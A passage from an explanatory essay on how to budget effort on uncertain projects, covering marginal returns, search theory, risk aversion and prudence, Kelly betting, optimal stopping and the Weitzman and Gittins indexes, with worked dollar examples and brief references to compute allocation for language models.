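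### Sharing a budget between projects

Suppose the contractor has only $30, and a second client also offers $100 for a task that is like the original except that its chance of being solvable is 0.4. If the contractor spends x on the original task and y on the new one, their marginal returns are 4 × exp(−x/20) and 2 × exp(−y/20) dollars. Whenever these differ, moving a little money to the task with the higher return raises the expected total. At the best division, every task that receives money has the same marginal return, and any task left out would return less on its first dollar.

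Here the two returns are equal when x is $13.86 more than y. The contractor should therefore spend $21.93 on the original task and $8.07 on the new one, for expected prizes of $66.56, compared with $63.32 for an even split and $62.15 for spending everything on the original task. With a total budget below $13.86, the contractor should spend nothing on the new task.

At the best division, both tasks have a marginal return of about $1.34. Economists call this the shadow price of the budget, meaning the value of one more dollar of budget. A manager who knows the shadow price can treat each project separately and fund it until its marginal return falls to that price. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this method to divide computation among questions for a language model. Each question gets the amount that maximises its expected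 accuracy minus a penalty for the computation it uses. If the contractor had more than $41.59, the shadow price would drop to $1 and the contractor would do better to keep the money above $41.59.

The classic version of this problem is the search for a lost object, the subject of a series of three papers that Koopman completed in 1957. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives the basic result for two regions. A ship whose sensor sweeps a strip of width W along a track of length L covers an area WL, counting overlaps. If the track is random and the target is somewhere in a region of area A, the ship misses it with probability exp(−WL/A). If the target has probability P of being in that region, the first kilometre of track there adds about P × W/A to the chance of finding it.

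The search should therefore start where the probability per unit of area is highest. Suppose a wreck has a 30% chance of lying in a region of 100 square kilometres and a 70% chance of lying in one of 1,000, and the ship's sensor sweeps a strip one kilometre wide. The first kilometre of track adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of success in the small region and 0.07 in the large one. The ship should start in the small region, although the wreck is probably in the large one. After about 145 kilometres without success, the probability per square kilometre is the same in both regions, and the ship should then spread its effort evenly over both.

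In 1975 Stone proved a general version of this result. Hong describes the procedure as gradually lowering the rate of return that a location must offer to receive more effort, until the budget runs out. If the chance of detection rises with effort at a steadily falling rate, as the theorem requires, the plan gives the highest chance of success at every moment, as judged by the searcher's own probabilities. A searcher can therefore follow it without knowing how long the budget will last. Engler notes that Koopman had already found a related property for two regions. If a search fails and more effort becomes available, the best division of the total effort is the same as if the searcher had known about the extra effort from the start.

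De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) extended Koopman's theory to detection curves other than Koopman's exponential one. De Guenin worked for the oil company Esso, and Engler gives oil exploration and mine prospecting as cases where the exponential curve is unsuitable.

AI systems can use the same rule to manage their own spending. *ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) applies it to programs that write code in four phases: planning, breaking the task into parts, writing, and revising. A language model estimates how much each phase would need to spend to reach about 50% and 90% of its potential quality. The method fits a curve to each phase's estimates, a × (1 − exp(−bx)), which has the same form as the contractor's success curve. It then divides the budget to equalise the marginal returns. On 150 programming tasks, with half the money the system would spend without a limit,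 the better of two versions achieved 94.4% of the unlimited system's score, compared with 88.1% when the language model chose the division directly.

When the model chose the split directly, it usually gave about half the money to revision and barely adjusted for the difficulty of the task. When it was given the fitted curves but still chose the split itself, it scored about four points lower than the calculation did, so part of the gain came from applying the rule correctly. But the main comparison counted the cost of estimating the curves separately. That cost was about a third of a budget half the usual size, and in a question-answering test with that smaller budget, the advantage was no longer statistically significant once the estimates were paid for out of it. An even split did as well as the calculation in that test because the phases were about equally useful.

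### When concentrating beats spreading

Equalising marginal returns can lead to the worst possible split if the success curves are S-shaped. Suppose the contractor has $20 for two tasks, each with a $100 prize and the success curve x²/(x² + 400). Spending $10 on each equalises the marginal returns but gives two 20% chances, worth $40 in total, which is less than any other split of the $20 would give. Spending all $20 on one task gives a 50% chance, worth $50.

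With $26, two divisions equalise the marginal returns, and neither is best.

| Division of $26 | Marginal returns equal? | Expected prizes |
|---|---|---|
| $26 and $0 | No | $62.83 |
| $20.16 and $5.84 | Yes | $58.26 |
| $13 and $13 | Yes | $59.40 |

For these two tasks, it is best to put the whole budget into one task when the budget is below about $28.28, and to split it equally when it is above that. A slight increase in the budget past this threshold therefore halves the favoured task's funding, from about $28.28 to $14.14.

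Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that this pattern is fairly general for two identical S-shaped projects. A small budget should go to one project, and once an equal split is best, it remains best for all larger budgets. With some curves, an unequal split is best for budgets in between, and one project gets less money as the budget grows. In one of their examples with two different projects, a small project gets the whole budget at first, then a large project gradually displaces it, and the small one returns when the budget is larger still. Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly.

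The same reasoning applies to public health. Bobtcheff and colleagues point out that if a country has very little of a drug that reduces new infections, sharing it equally among regions may have little benefit. Their analysis maximises the expected total and gives no weight to fairness between regions, though a government might reasonably care about that fairness.

### Does a best amount always exist?

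Unlike the examples so far, some problems have no best budget. Suppose a task has no chance of success with a budget of $30 or less and a 60% chance with any budget above $30. With a $100 prize, $30.01 is a good budget, $30.001 is better, and $30.0001 is better still. The contractor can bring the expected payoff as close to $30 as they like but can't reach it. If a budget of exactly $30 also gave a 60% chance, it would be the best choice.

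Gupta proves that a best action exists under four conditions:

- The set of actions must be compact, which for budgets means that there is a maximum and that the end points are included. (There is also a technical requirement that budgets automatically meet.)
- The payoff must vary continuously with the action and the outcome.
- Payoffs can be arbitrarily large, but the largest gains and losses must be unlikely enough that the average stays finite under every action.
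- Small changes in the action must have small effects on the probabilities. More exactly, as one action approaches another, the average of any continuous function of the outcome must approach its average under the other action, provided those averages are finite.

In the contract, a budget above $100 can never be profitable, so the contractor needs to consider only amounts from $0 to $100. For a project that either succeeds or fails, the last condition only requires p(x) to be continuous, which rules out the jump at $30. Gupta also shows that this condition can't be weakened without restricting the problem in some other way. Whenever it fails, some payoff function satisfies the other conditions but makes expected payoff jump down at the limit, so the usual guarantee of a best action no longer applies.

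Earlier results for act-dependent probabilities relied on stronger assumptions. The monotone likelihood ratio property requires better outcomes to be stronger evidence of higher effort. The convexity of distribution functions condition requires extra effort to reduce the chance of falling at or below any given result, with each further unit reducing it by less. For a success-or-failure project, these conditions mean that effort always improves the odds and that returns diminish throughout. The S-shaped curve violates the convexity condition, but it is continuous, so Gupta's theorem still guarantees that a best budget exists.

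The theorem also covers choices that make both very good and very bad results more likely. In Gupta's example, a physician chooses the dose of an experimental cancer drug, and a higher dose widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions. This violates both of the older conditions, but a best dose still exists. The result matters mainly for mathematical models in which the amount can vary continuously. A contractor who budgets in whole cents up to $100 has a finite number of options, so one of them must be best. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the best amount.

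### When the slope condition misleads

The first-order approach replaces the requirement that a person choose the best action with a weaker one, that the slope of their expected payoff be zero at the action they choose. Economists use it especially often in models where one person pays another for work the payer can't observe. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, calls this substitution "generally invalid" because the slope can also be zero at an action that isn't the best.

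The S-shaped task shows how costly the error can be. Suppose a client would gain $70 from a solution and has to choose a prize. The client knows the success curve but can't observe the contractor's effort. If the client assumes the contractor will choose the upper solution of V × p′(x) = 1, the best prize appears to be about $38, with about $19 of work and a 47% chance of success. But the contractor would lose about $1 on average by doing that work, and so does none. A prize slightly above $40 would make about $20 of work worthwhile and give the client an expected gain of about $15.

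Rogerson identified conditions under which the approach is safe, including the monotone likelihood ratio and convexity conditions. Jewitt (1988) proposed alternatives in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, arguing that the convexity condition was too restrictive and that the existing results didn't work when the payer could observe more than one measure of performance.

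The approach may work more often than these conditions suggest. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) reports numerical experiments with 25 versions of a model in which a worker's hidden effort affects revenue of around $100,000. None met the known sufficient conditions, but the approach gave the right answer for almost all plausible values of the worker's outside options. Most failures occurred when those options were poor. In the model, the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, so each extra unit costs more than the last. In the S-shaped task, each extra unit costs the same and the early dollars achieve little, so these results are weak evidence that the slope condition is safe there.

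To find the best budget for a single project, the contractor can list every budget that satisfies V × p′(x) = 1, along with the smallest and largest budgets allowed, and compare their expected net payoffs. If the success curve is smooth, the best budget must be one of these. For the S-shaped task with a $35 prize and a maximum budget of $35, the candidates are $0, $7.37, $17.07 and $35, and only $0 avoids an expected loss.

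## Adjust for risk aversion and a limited budget

The best budget of $27.73 assumes that the contractor cares only about expected dollars and can afford to lose that much. If the contractor has the same goal but only $20, the best choice is to spend all of it, because the marginal return at $20 is still $1.47 per extra dollar. But a failed attempt would then leave the contractor with nothing, so most people would hold some money back.

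Economists describe this kind of caution with a utility function, which gives the value to the agent of each level of wealth. For a risk-averse agent, each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so losing $20 hurts more than winning $20 helps. The logarithm is a common choice, and under it every doubling of wealth is worth the same. A contractor with log utility and wealth w chooses x to maximise

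p(x) × ln(w − x + 100) + (1 − p(x)) × ln(w − x).

With $20, this contractor would spend about $7. In other cases, caution might lead someone to spend more, because effort makes failure less likely.

### Paying to make a loss less likely

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who studied this trade-off in 1972, called paying to make a loss less likely self-protection and paying to make it smaller self-insurance. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives examples from computer security. Firewalls and staff training make a successful attack less likely, while backups limit the damage if one happens.

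The $100 contract is self-protection if we count missing the prize as the loss. An example of self-insurance would be accepting a smaller prize in exchange for a partial fee if the attempt fails.

More risk-averse people should spend more on self-insurance, which moves money from the good outcome to the bad one. But they need not spend more on self-protection, as Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed, because although it makes failure less likely, it takes the same amount from both outcomes and so leaves them with less money if they fail.

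Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, considers someone with $200 who has a 65% chance of losing $100 and can pay $30 to reduce that chance to 35%. The payment lowers the expected loss by exactly $30, so someone who cares only about expected dollars is indifferent. The table adds three cases in which $30 buys the same 30-point reduction. The last two columns give the certain wealth that a person with log utility would find equally good.

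| Chance of loss without paying | Chance of loss after paying | Expected wealth, either way | Value without paying | Value after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | $100 | $100.00 | $91.35 |
| 65% | 35% | $135 | $127.46 | $124.62 |
| 35% | 5% | $165 | $156.92 | $162.62 |
| 30% | 0% | $170 | $162.45 | $170.00 |

Every risk-averse person would refuse to pay $30 if it turned a sure $100 loss into a gamble, and would accept if it eliminated the risk. The person with log utility pays if the initial chance of loss is below about 53%. The contractor starts in the first, unfavourable position, because failure is certain without any work.

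### A threshold for spending more

Jullien, Salanié and Salanié (1999), in *Should More Risk-Averse Agents Exert More Effort?*, found a general version of this pattern. The more risk-averse of two agents spends more if and only if the probability of failure at the less risk-averse agent's best budget is below a threshold. This assumes that expected utility has a single peak as effort increases.

The threshold is easy to derive when the other agent cares only about expected dollars. At that agent's best budget, one more dollar of effort adds exactly a dollar to the expected prize. For the risk-averse agent, we can measure utility in units that make the $100 prize worth 100. Losing a dollar then costs more than 1 after a failure, say a, and less than 1 after a success, say b. If q is the probability of failure, the extra dollar of effort is worthwhile when q × a + (1 − q) × b is less than 1,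 which means

q < (1 − b)/(a − b).

In the contract, spending $27.73 leaves a 40% chance of failure. For a contractor with $100 and log utility, a is about 1.59 and b is about 0.67, which puts the threshold at 36%. Since 40% is above the threshold, the contractor should spend less than $27.73.

| Wealth | Threshold for failure probability | Best effort with log utility | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
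| $40 | 18% | $18.07 | 48% |
| $100 | 36% | $26.84 | 59% |
| $300 | 45% | $28.05 | 60% |

The contractor with $300 is risk-averse but spends slightly more than $27.73. As wealth increases further, the best amount to spend falls back towards $27.73, because the value of a dollar hardly changes over a range of $100. Risk aversion makes a large difference only to the contractor with $40, who would have about $12 left after spending $27.73 and failing.

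The threshold is hard to use in practice because it depends on both agents' utility functions. George Sweeney and Randolph Beard proved a related result in 1992, which Peter's survey describes. Under expected utility, for any two people, there is some technology with which the first spends more on self-protection and another with which the second does, so neither is consistently more cautious.

### Prudence

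In Peter's example, where $30 reduces the chance of loss from 65% to 35%, the payment changes neither the mean nor the variance of final wealth. A person with log utility still refuses to pay. The payment changes the less likely outcome from a good one, a 35% chance of keeping all $200, to a bad one, a 35% chance of ending up with $70.

Economists call someone who dislikes this change prudent. The value of an extra dollar falls as a risk-averse person gets richer, and for a prudent person it falls more and more slowly, which means the third derivative of their utility function is positive. Miles Kimball introduced the term in 1990 for the property that leads people to save more when their future income becomes riskier. A person with log utility is prudent. A person with quadratic utility is risk-averse but would be indifferent in Peter's example, because the third derivative is zero.

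According to Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt's original example used quadratic utility and found that risk aversion increases self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is below one half. In 2005, Louis Eeckhoudt and Christian Gollier added prudence to the analysis. If an agent who cares only about expected dollars would choose a budget with a failure probability of exactly one half, every prudent agent chooses a smaller budget than that agent. If that failure probability is above one half, every agent who is both risk-averse and prudent also chooses a smaller budget. If it is below one half, risk aversion favours more effort and prudence favours less, so the net effect can go either way.

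With a prize of $66.67, a budget of $19.62 maximizes the contractor's expected dollars and leaves a 50% chance of failure. For that prize or any smaller one, a risk-averse and prudent contractor should therefore never spend more than one who cares only about expected dollars. With the $100 prize, the chance of failure is 40% and the theorem is inconclusive, so the result depends on wealth.

*Who should exert more effort?* (Peter, 2020) argues that when a loss is fairly likely, the prudent thing is to keep money for the bad outcome, even though in ordinary speech a prudent person takes precautions. The paper also extends the theorem to comparisons between two risk-averse agents. The threshold is still one half, but it applies after weighting each outcome's probability by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome. For the contractor with $100 and log utility, the weighted probability of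 failure is 62%, up from 41% unweighted. Anyone with the same wealth who is both more risk-averse and more averse to this kind of downside risk should therefore spend less than $26.84. For example, a contractor whose utility is −1/wealth would spend about $23.

### The Kelly criterion when the stake changes the odds

Gamblers have a separate reason to use logarithms. Under the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, a gambler bets the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. This gives the highest long-run growth rate if the gambler can keep making favourable bets in proportion to wealth.

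*At What Frequency Should the Kelly Bettor Bet?* (2018) gives 2p − 1 as the best fraction of wealth to stake on an even-money bet when the probability of winning, p, is above one half. For the 60% coin from the first section, that is 20%, or $5 of the initial $25, and wealth grows by about 2% per flip in the long run. Betting 40% each time slowly loses money in the long run, even though every bet has a positive expected gain.

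Misjudging the odds can therefore be expensive. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) approximates the growth rate of a gambler's money for small advantages as 2aδ − a²/2, where a is the fraction bet and δ is how far the probability of winning exceeds one half. Growth is fastest when a is 2δ. A gambler who thinks δ is twice its true value bets twice the best fraction, and the growth rate falls to zero.

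*Kelly criterion for variable pay-off* (2014) explains that the classical criterion assumes a constant probability of winning, p, and a constant payoff per dollar. Neither is constant in the contract. Suppose a contractor treats $27.73 of effort as an ordinary bet with a 60% chance of a $72.27 profit. The odds are about 2.6 to 1, so Kelly's formula, p − (1 − p)/2.6, recommends staking about 45% of wealth, which means a contractor with $300 would spend $134 for a chance at a $100 prize.

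The contractor can still maximise expected log wealth, but needs a different condition for the best amount:

p′(x) × ln((w − x + 100)/(w − x)) = p(x)/(w − x + 100) + (1 − p(x))/(w − x).

The left side, which has no counterpart in the classical criterion, is the benefit of slightly better odds. The right side is the expected cost of one more dollar. The solutions, shown in the table above, are 45% of wealth for the contractor with $40, 27% for the one with $100 and 9% for the one with $300. The fraction isn't constant because the prize doesn't grow with the contractor's wealth. For the same reason, the long-run growth argument is weaker here, and log utility is best seen as one reasonable description of caution.

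### Limits on the worst losses

Many firms control risk by limiting bad outcomes instead of using a utility function. A common measure is value-at-risk. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that losses have at least a 95% chance of staying at or below.

Chong studies how someone who uses such a measure should divide spending between self-protection and self-insurance. With value-at-risk, the best plan never needs both. The best choice is either to do nothing, to reduce the probability of loss just far enough to meet the threshold, or to spend only on making the loss smaller. If the measure is instead tail value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, reducing the size of a loss affects how much it helps to make the loss less likely, and the best plan may combine the two.

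For this contract, the choice of threshold can strongly affect effort. The failure probability never falls below 20%, so a manager who minimises value-at-risk at the 95% level would spend nothing. At the 70% level, the same manager would spend $41.59, exactly enough to reduce the failure probability to 30%. Neither amount is close to the budget that maximises expected dollars.

The agent in Chong's model chooses once, while *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) lets the agent change how it divides spending between self-protection and self-insurance over time. A town, for example, could shift money between reinforcing its levees and moving property out of the flood zone.

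### Uncertainty about how well effort works

So far we have assumed that the contractor knows the success curve. In 2021, Lu Li and Richard Peter examined whether people should put in more effort when outside conditions make them less sure how well it will work. In the contractor's case, this uncertainty can call for either more effort or less.

Suppose the success rate on a solvable task is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.08 per dollar, so the average is still 1/20. The contractor must choose a budget before finding out which. An agent who maximises expected utility can average the two success curves, since each attempt still ends in either success or failure. For a contractor who cares only about expected dollars, the best budget with a $100 prize falls from $27.73 to about $23. With a $1,000 prize, it rises from about $74 to about $104. The larger prize justifies continuing well past the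 point where a fast task would probably have been solved, in case the task is slow.

Some people also dislike not knowing the probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Peter's survey describes two papers that reached opposite conclusions about its effect. In 2011, Arthur Snow found that it increases self-protection, assuming that effort reduces both the probability of loss and the uncertainty about that probability. In 2013, David Alary, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich dropped that assumption and found a condition under which ambiguity aversion reduces self-protection.

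The cost of effort may also be uncertain, as when a client has only an estimate of a lawyer's fees. Crainich and Menegatti (2021), in *Self-protection with random costs*, replace a known cost per unit of effort with a random one that has the same average. If the agent pays whether or not the loss occurs, risk-averse and prudent agents reduce their effort, as long as a 1% increase in effort reduces the probability of loss by less than 2%. The condition is needed because a random cost is harder to bear after a loss, which gives the agent a reason to make the loss less likely. In the contract, a 1% increase in effort never reduces the failure probability by more than about 0.7%, so a prudent contractor should put in less effort when costs are uncertain.

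### When the money is due

If payment depends on success, effort no longer makes failure worse. In 2009, Liqun Liu, Andrew Rettenmaier and Thomas Saving studied such arrangements, including those in which lawyers charge only if they win.

Suppose the contractor hires a specialist who charges x only if the specialist finds a solution, with the same success curve as before. Failure then costs the contractor nothing, however large the promised fee. A contractor who cares only about expected dollars should offer about $30. One with $40 and log utility should offer about $36, twice the $18 they would spend in advance. When payment is due only on success, a more risk-averse person should always choose more effort.

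Effort can also come long before its benefit. In 2009, Mario Menegatti analysed a model in which the agent pays for effort in one period and faces the possible loss in the next. Paying makes the agent poorer now but doesn't make the later loss any worse. Menegatti found that risk aversion and prudence can then both favour more effort, if a risk-neutral agent would choose a loss probability of at most one half and would have the same expected consumption in both periods.

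For example, suppose the contractor has $127.73 this year and will have $40 next year, plus the $100 prize if the work succeeds. If the contractor spends $27.73 on the task, expected consumption is $100 in each year. A contractor with log utility should spend about $31.50, more than a contractor who cares only about expected dollars should.

This result assumes that the contractor can't save. Peter showed in 2017 that allowing people to save and borrow restores the one-period results. Prudent people save to prepare for a possible loss. Saving leaves them with less money now, so spending on effort hurts more. It also makes the later loss easier to bear, so effort becomes less valuable. If the contractor in the example can save at zero interest, the best plan is to save about $15 and spend about $26 on the task.

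Huber (2021), in *Comparative risk aversion in two periods*, points out that these comparisons don't isolate risk aversion, because in the usual two-period model a more curved utility function also means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption over time. Huber uses preferences that separate the two and finds that, as in the one-period model, greater risk aversion increases self-protection if the probability of loss is low enough. This holds with or without saving.

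*Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (Xie, Wu and Zou, 2026) extends the two-period problem to people who face a second risk they can't control and who may value money differently depending on circumstances such as their health. It gives conditions under which people remain averse to the main risk despite the second one. These conditions depend on how the two risks are correlated, which makes general advice even harder to give.

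### What people do in experiments

Laboratory studies support the prediction about prudence better than any simple rule about risk aversion. Peter's survey reports that Miriam Krieger and Thomas Mayrhofer found in 2017 that more prudent participants invested less in self-protection, while risk aversion had no effect. Takehito Masuda and Eungsik Lee reached the same conclusion in 2019. *Insurance decisions under nonperformance risk and ambiguity* (Lambregts, van Bruggen and Bleichrodt, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to buy insurance that might fail to pay, a decision with the same mathematical form as self-protection. Prudence again reduced self-protection, but risk aversion increased it, particularly when the probability of loss was below one half.

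The mixed results for risk aversion don't contradict the theory, which allows an effect in either direction. But Lambregts and colleagues note that Masuda and Lee's participants made too little effort whether the loss came early or late. Masuda and Lee concluded that expected utility couldn't account for this, and suggested that people misweight probabilities. If a fall in the chance of loss from 60% to 50% feels smaller than it is, the effort needed to achieve it will seem less worthwhile. *The prevention puzzle*, a 2022 article by Han Bleichrodt, names this insensitivity to changes in probability as one of three factors that seem to lead clearly to too little prevention. The other two are prudence and loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

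People may also respond to risk in ways that choices between monetary gambles don't capture. *The Impact of Risk Aversion and Stress on the Incentive Effect* describes an experiment on performance pay, in which working harder can expose a participant to more risk. About 16.5% of participants didn't perform better under performance pay. This was more common among the more risk-averse, who made less effort when it increased their exposure to risk. They also reported more stress, so deliberate choice doesn't fully explain the result.

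There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. One exception in Peter's survey is a 2019 study of flu vaccination by Mayrhofer and Hendrik Schmitz, who found that more prudent people were slightly less likely to get vaccinated and that risk aversion made no difference. Peter calls the lack of empirical work the literature's biggest shortcoming, and asks for data on how much households and firms spend on safety.

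## Set a rule for when to stop

Suppose the contractor no longer has to commit the whole budget in advance, but pays for the work a dollar at a time, sees a solution as soon as it appears, and can stop at any point. The contractor then has to decide whether to spend the next dollar.

Let q be the probability that the task is solvable, given that all the work so far has failed. The next dollar brings success with a probability of about q/20, so it adds qV/20 dollars to the expected prize. It is worth spending as long as

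qV/20 ≥ 1.

With a $100 prize, the contractor should continue until q falls to 0.2.

Bayes' rule gives q after x dollars of failed work:

q = 0.8 exp(−x/20) / (0.8 exp(−x/20) + 0.2).

The calculation is easier with odds. At the start, the odds that the task is solvable are 4 to 1, and every $13.86 spent without success halves them. After four halvings they are 1 to 4, so q is 0.2. The contractor should spend at most 20 × ln 16, or about $55.45.

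| Spent without success | Chance that the task is solvable | Expected prize from the next dollar | Chance of getting this far without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 80% | $4.00 | 100% |
| $20 | 60% | $2.98 | 49% |
| $40 | 35% | $1.76 | 31% |
| $55.45 | 20% | $1.00 | 25% |
| $60 | 17% | $0.83 | 24% |

Keller and colleagues derive the general version of this limit. Total effort depends only on the belief at the start, the belief at which work stops, and the success rate. The pace of the work makes no difference, so a contractor who works twice as fast reaches the same $55.45 limit in half the time.

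### Why the limit is higher than the best advance budget

The limit is exactly twice the $27.73 that was worth committing in advance. (The doubling is a coincidence, since with a $200 prize the limit is about $72 and the best advance budget is about $42.) The contractor succeeds with probability 0.75, spends about $26 on average, and has an expected net payoff of about $49, compared with $32 for the best advance budget.

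Someone who commits $55.45 in advance always pays the last dollar, which adds only 25 cents to the expected prize. Someone who pays as they go reaches that dollar only one time in four, so planning to spend it costs 25 cents on average. In general, the best limit satisfies

V × p′(x) = 1 − p(x).

The right side is the chance that the work is still unfinished after x dollars. With an advance commitment it would be 1.

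Most of the improvement comes from not paying for work after the solution appears. If the contractor kept the limit at $27.73 but paid as they went, the expected net payoff would rise by about $10. Raising the limit to $55.45 would add about $6.50 more.

Few projects offer a chance to stop after every dollar spent. The next table shows the best plan if the contractor must pay for the work in blocks and learns only at the end of each block whether the work has succeeded.

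| When the contractor can stop | Best limit | Expected net payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never, once committed | $27.73 | $32.27 |
| After every $20 | $60 | $39.97 |
| After every $10 | $50 | $44.77 |
| At any time | $55.45 | $48.91 |

Even fairly infrequent reviews capture much of the benefit. Switching from $20 blocks to $10 blocks is worth $4.80, so the contractor shouldn't pay more than that for the extra reviews.

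Following the best rule sometimes means abandoning a task that has a solution. The contractor gives up on a quarter of all tasks, and one in five of those is solvable. If somebody else later solves one of them, that doesn't show that stopping was a mistake. But a contractor who was certain the task was solvable should never stop, because each dollar would add $5 to the expected prize however much had already been spent without success.

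### When looking one step ahead is enough

The contractor's rule compares stopping now with spending one more dollar and then stopping. Statisticians call this a one-step look-ahead rule. It ignores everything that might happen after the next dollar, so it isn't obvious that it gives the best plan.

It does in this case because q can only fall until a solution ends the work. Once the next dollar isn't worth spending, no later dollar will be either. Stopping problems with this property are called monotone, and the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that the one-step rule is optimal for them, provided some extra conditions hold if the process could go on forever. Ross (1969) gave sufficient conditions for the rule to be optimal in continuous time, where the step is infinitely small.

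Without monotonicity, the rule can lead you to stop too early. *Learning While Searching in the Continuous-Time Parking Problem* (2026) considers a driver who must decide whether to take a free space or drive on. Taking the space may look better than driving to the next free one, but at a later space, driving on may look better. The paper's numerical results show that the one-step rule isn't always best. The rule also fails for projects whose chances improve as money goes in. Examples are the S-shaped task, where the first dollar adds only 25 cents to the expected prize, and the slow-starting options in *A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025).

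### Paying for information first

A first stage can be worth paying for even if it produces only information. Suppose a client offers $60 for a finished project. A $10 study will reveal whether completing it costs $20 or $100, and the two are equally likely.

If the contractor promises in advance to finish, the expected cost is $10 + $60 = $70, and the project loses $10 on average. If the contractor is free to stop after the study, they complete the project only when that costs $20. The expected payoff is then

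−10 + 0.5 × (60 − 20) = $10.

Being able to stop is worth $20 because it avoids a $40 loss half the time, so the contractor should pay up to $20 for the study. Under a one-step rule, the contractor would reject the study, because paying for it and then always stopping would lose $10.

The study is valuable only because its result can change the decision. If the two possible completion costs were $20 and $50, the contractor would finish the project either way, so the freedom to stop would be worth nothing.

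In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 1993), Pindyck built a general model of such projects. In one example, a firm spends $1 on a first phase that has an even chance of completing the project. If it doesn't, a second phase costs another $4. The finished project is worth $2.80 and the expected cost of completing it is $3, so by a standard calculation the firm should not invest. But if the firm plans to abandon the project if the first phase doesn't complete it, it spends $1 for an even chance at $2.80, an expected profit of 40 cents.

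Pindyck calls this technical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how much work a project needs, which only doing the work can resolve. It makes firms more willing to start. In the version of the model without interest, the firm should invest as long as the expected cost of completion is below

(1 + β²/2) × V,

where β measures the technical uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost, β² is 0.4, and the firm should start a project even if its expected cost is up to 20% more than its value. If the two are equal, the figure is 50%.

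Input cost uncertainty has the opposite effect. Labour prices, material prices and regulations change whether or not the firm is building, so the firm can learn about them by waiting. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents. If interest is zero, waiting a year and investing only if the cost falls gains 60 cents on average.

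Pindyck applied the model to American nuclear power plants at the end of 1982, about three years after the Three Mile Island accident. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000, and the average plant had an expected cost of $1,435 per kilowatt. The table gives the highest expected cost at which building was worthwhile.

| Uncertainty in the model | Highest acceptable cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
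| None | $1,550 |
| Technical only | $1,609 to $1,881 |
| Technical, and low input cost uncertainty | $1,260 to $1,293 |
| Technical, and high input cost uncertainty | $871 to $887 |

The average plant was therefore worth building if only technical uncertainty mattered, but not once uncertainty about input costs was included. Most of that uncertainty came from unpredictable changes in regulation. On the high estimate, it would have made sense to halt plants that were about 40% complete, and Pindyck concludes that this seems to justify some of the cancellations utilities made at the time. However, the model assumes that a utility can stop and restart construction for free. If restarting is expensive, halting a plant to wait for better news is less attractive than it is in the model.

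### Choosing which project to try next

A person with several possible projects must decide which to try first and when to stop. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solved a version of this problem in which each project is a closed box. Opening a box costs a known amount and reveals a reward drawn from a known distribution. The searcher, whom Weitzman named Pandora, can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best reward.

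Weitzman gives each box an index, which he calls its reservation price. Imagine that Pandora already has a guaranteed reward of z and may pay c to open one more box, keeping whichever reward is larger. The index is the value of z at which she doesn't mind whether she opens it. If v is the reward in the box and there is no delay, z satisfies

c = E[max(v − z, 0)],

where E stands for the average. Pandora should always open the box with the highest index next, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the index of every closed box. Each index depends only on its own box, so she can work out the order before she starts.

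This order can put the option that is worth less on its own first. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should develop omega first, because the expected value is 56.3 if it starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the company doesn't need alpha, and if omega fails, it can still develop alpha. This is why the bottom end of a box's distribution doesn't affect its index, while a small chance of a very large reward raises it.

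If a box costs c to open and contains a reward R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, its index is R − c/p. When the rewards are equal, the rule is to start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar. Suppose a client will pay $100 for a solution, and there are two unrelated methods of finding one. The first costs $30 and works 60% of the time, while the second costs $5 and works 20% of the time. Their indexes are $50 and $75. Starting with the cheap method gives an expected net payoff of $39, compared with $36 for starting with the expensive one. A one-step rule would start with the expensive method, because its expected gain on its own is $30, compared with $15 for the cheap one. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives a similar example and notes that in other cases the one-step rule can fall short by an arbitrarily large amount.

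### Projects that can be abandoned partway

In Weitzman's model, a firm either pays the full cost of opening a box or leaves it closed. He noted that the model leaves out research that a firm pays for gradually and can abandon partway. Scully and Terenin's tutorial explains a more general index, named after the statistician John Gittins, that covers projects with several stages. The rule is still to work on whichever project currently has the highest index. This rule is optimal if the projects are independent and each one changes only when someone works on it.

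Pindyck suggests treating each dollar spent on a project as a separate box that contains some progress. In the contract example, the next dollar of work succeeds with probability q/20, so its index is 100 − 20/q. The index starts at $75 and reaches zero when q is 0.2, at which point the contractor stops. Suppose a second, unrelated method has a 40% chance of being sound and the same success rate, so its index starts at $50. The contractor should use the first method until its q has fallen to 0.4, after about $36 of failed work, and then divide further effort equally between the two.

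### When the index rule fails

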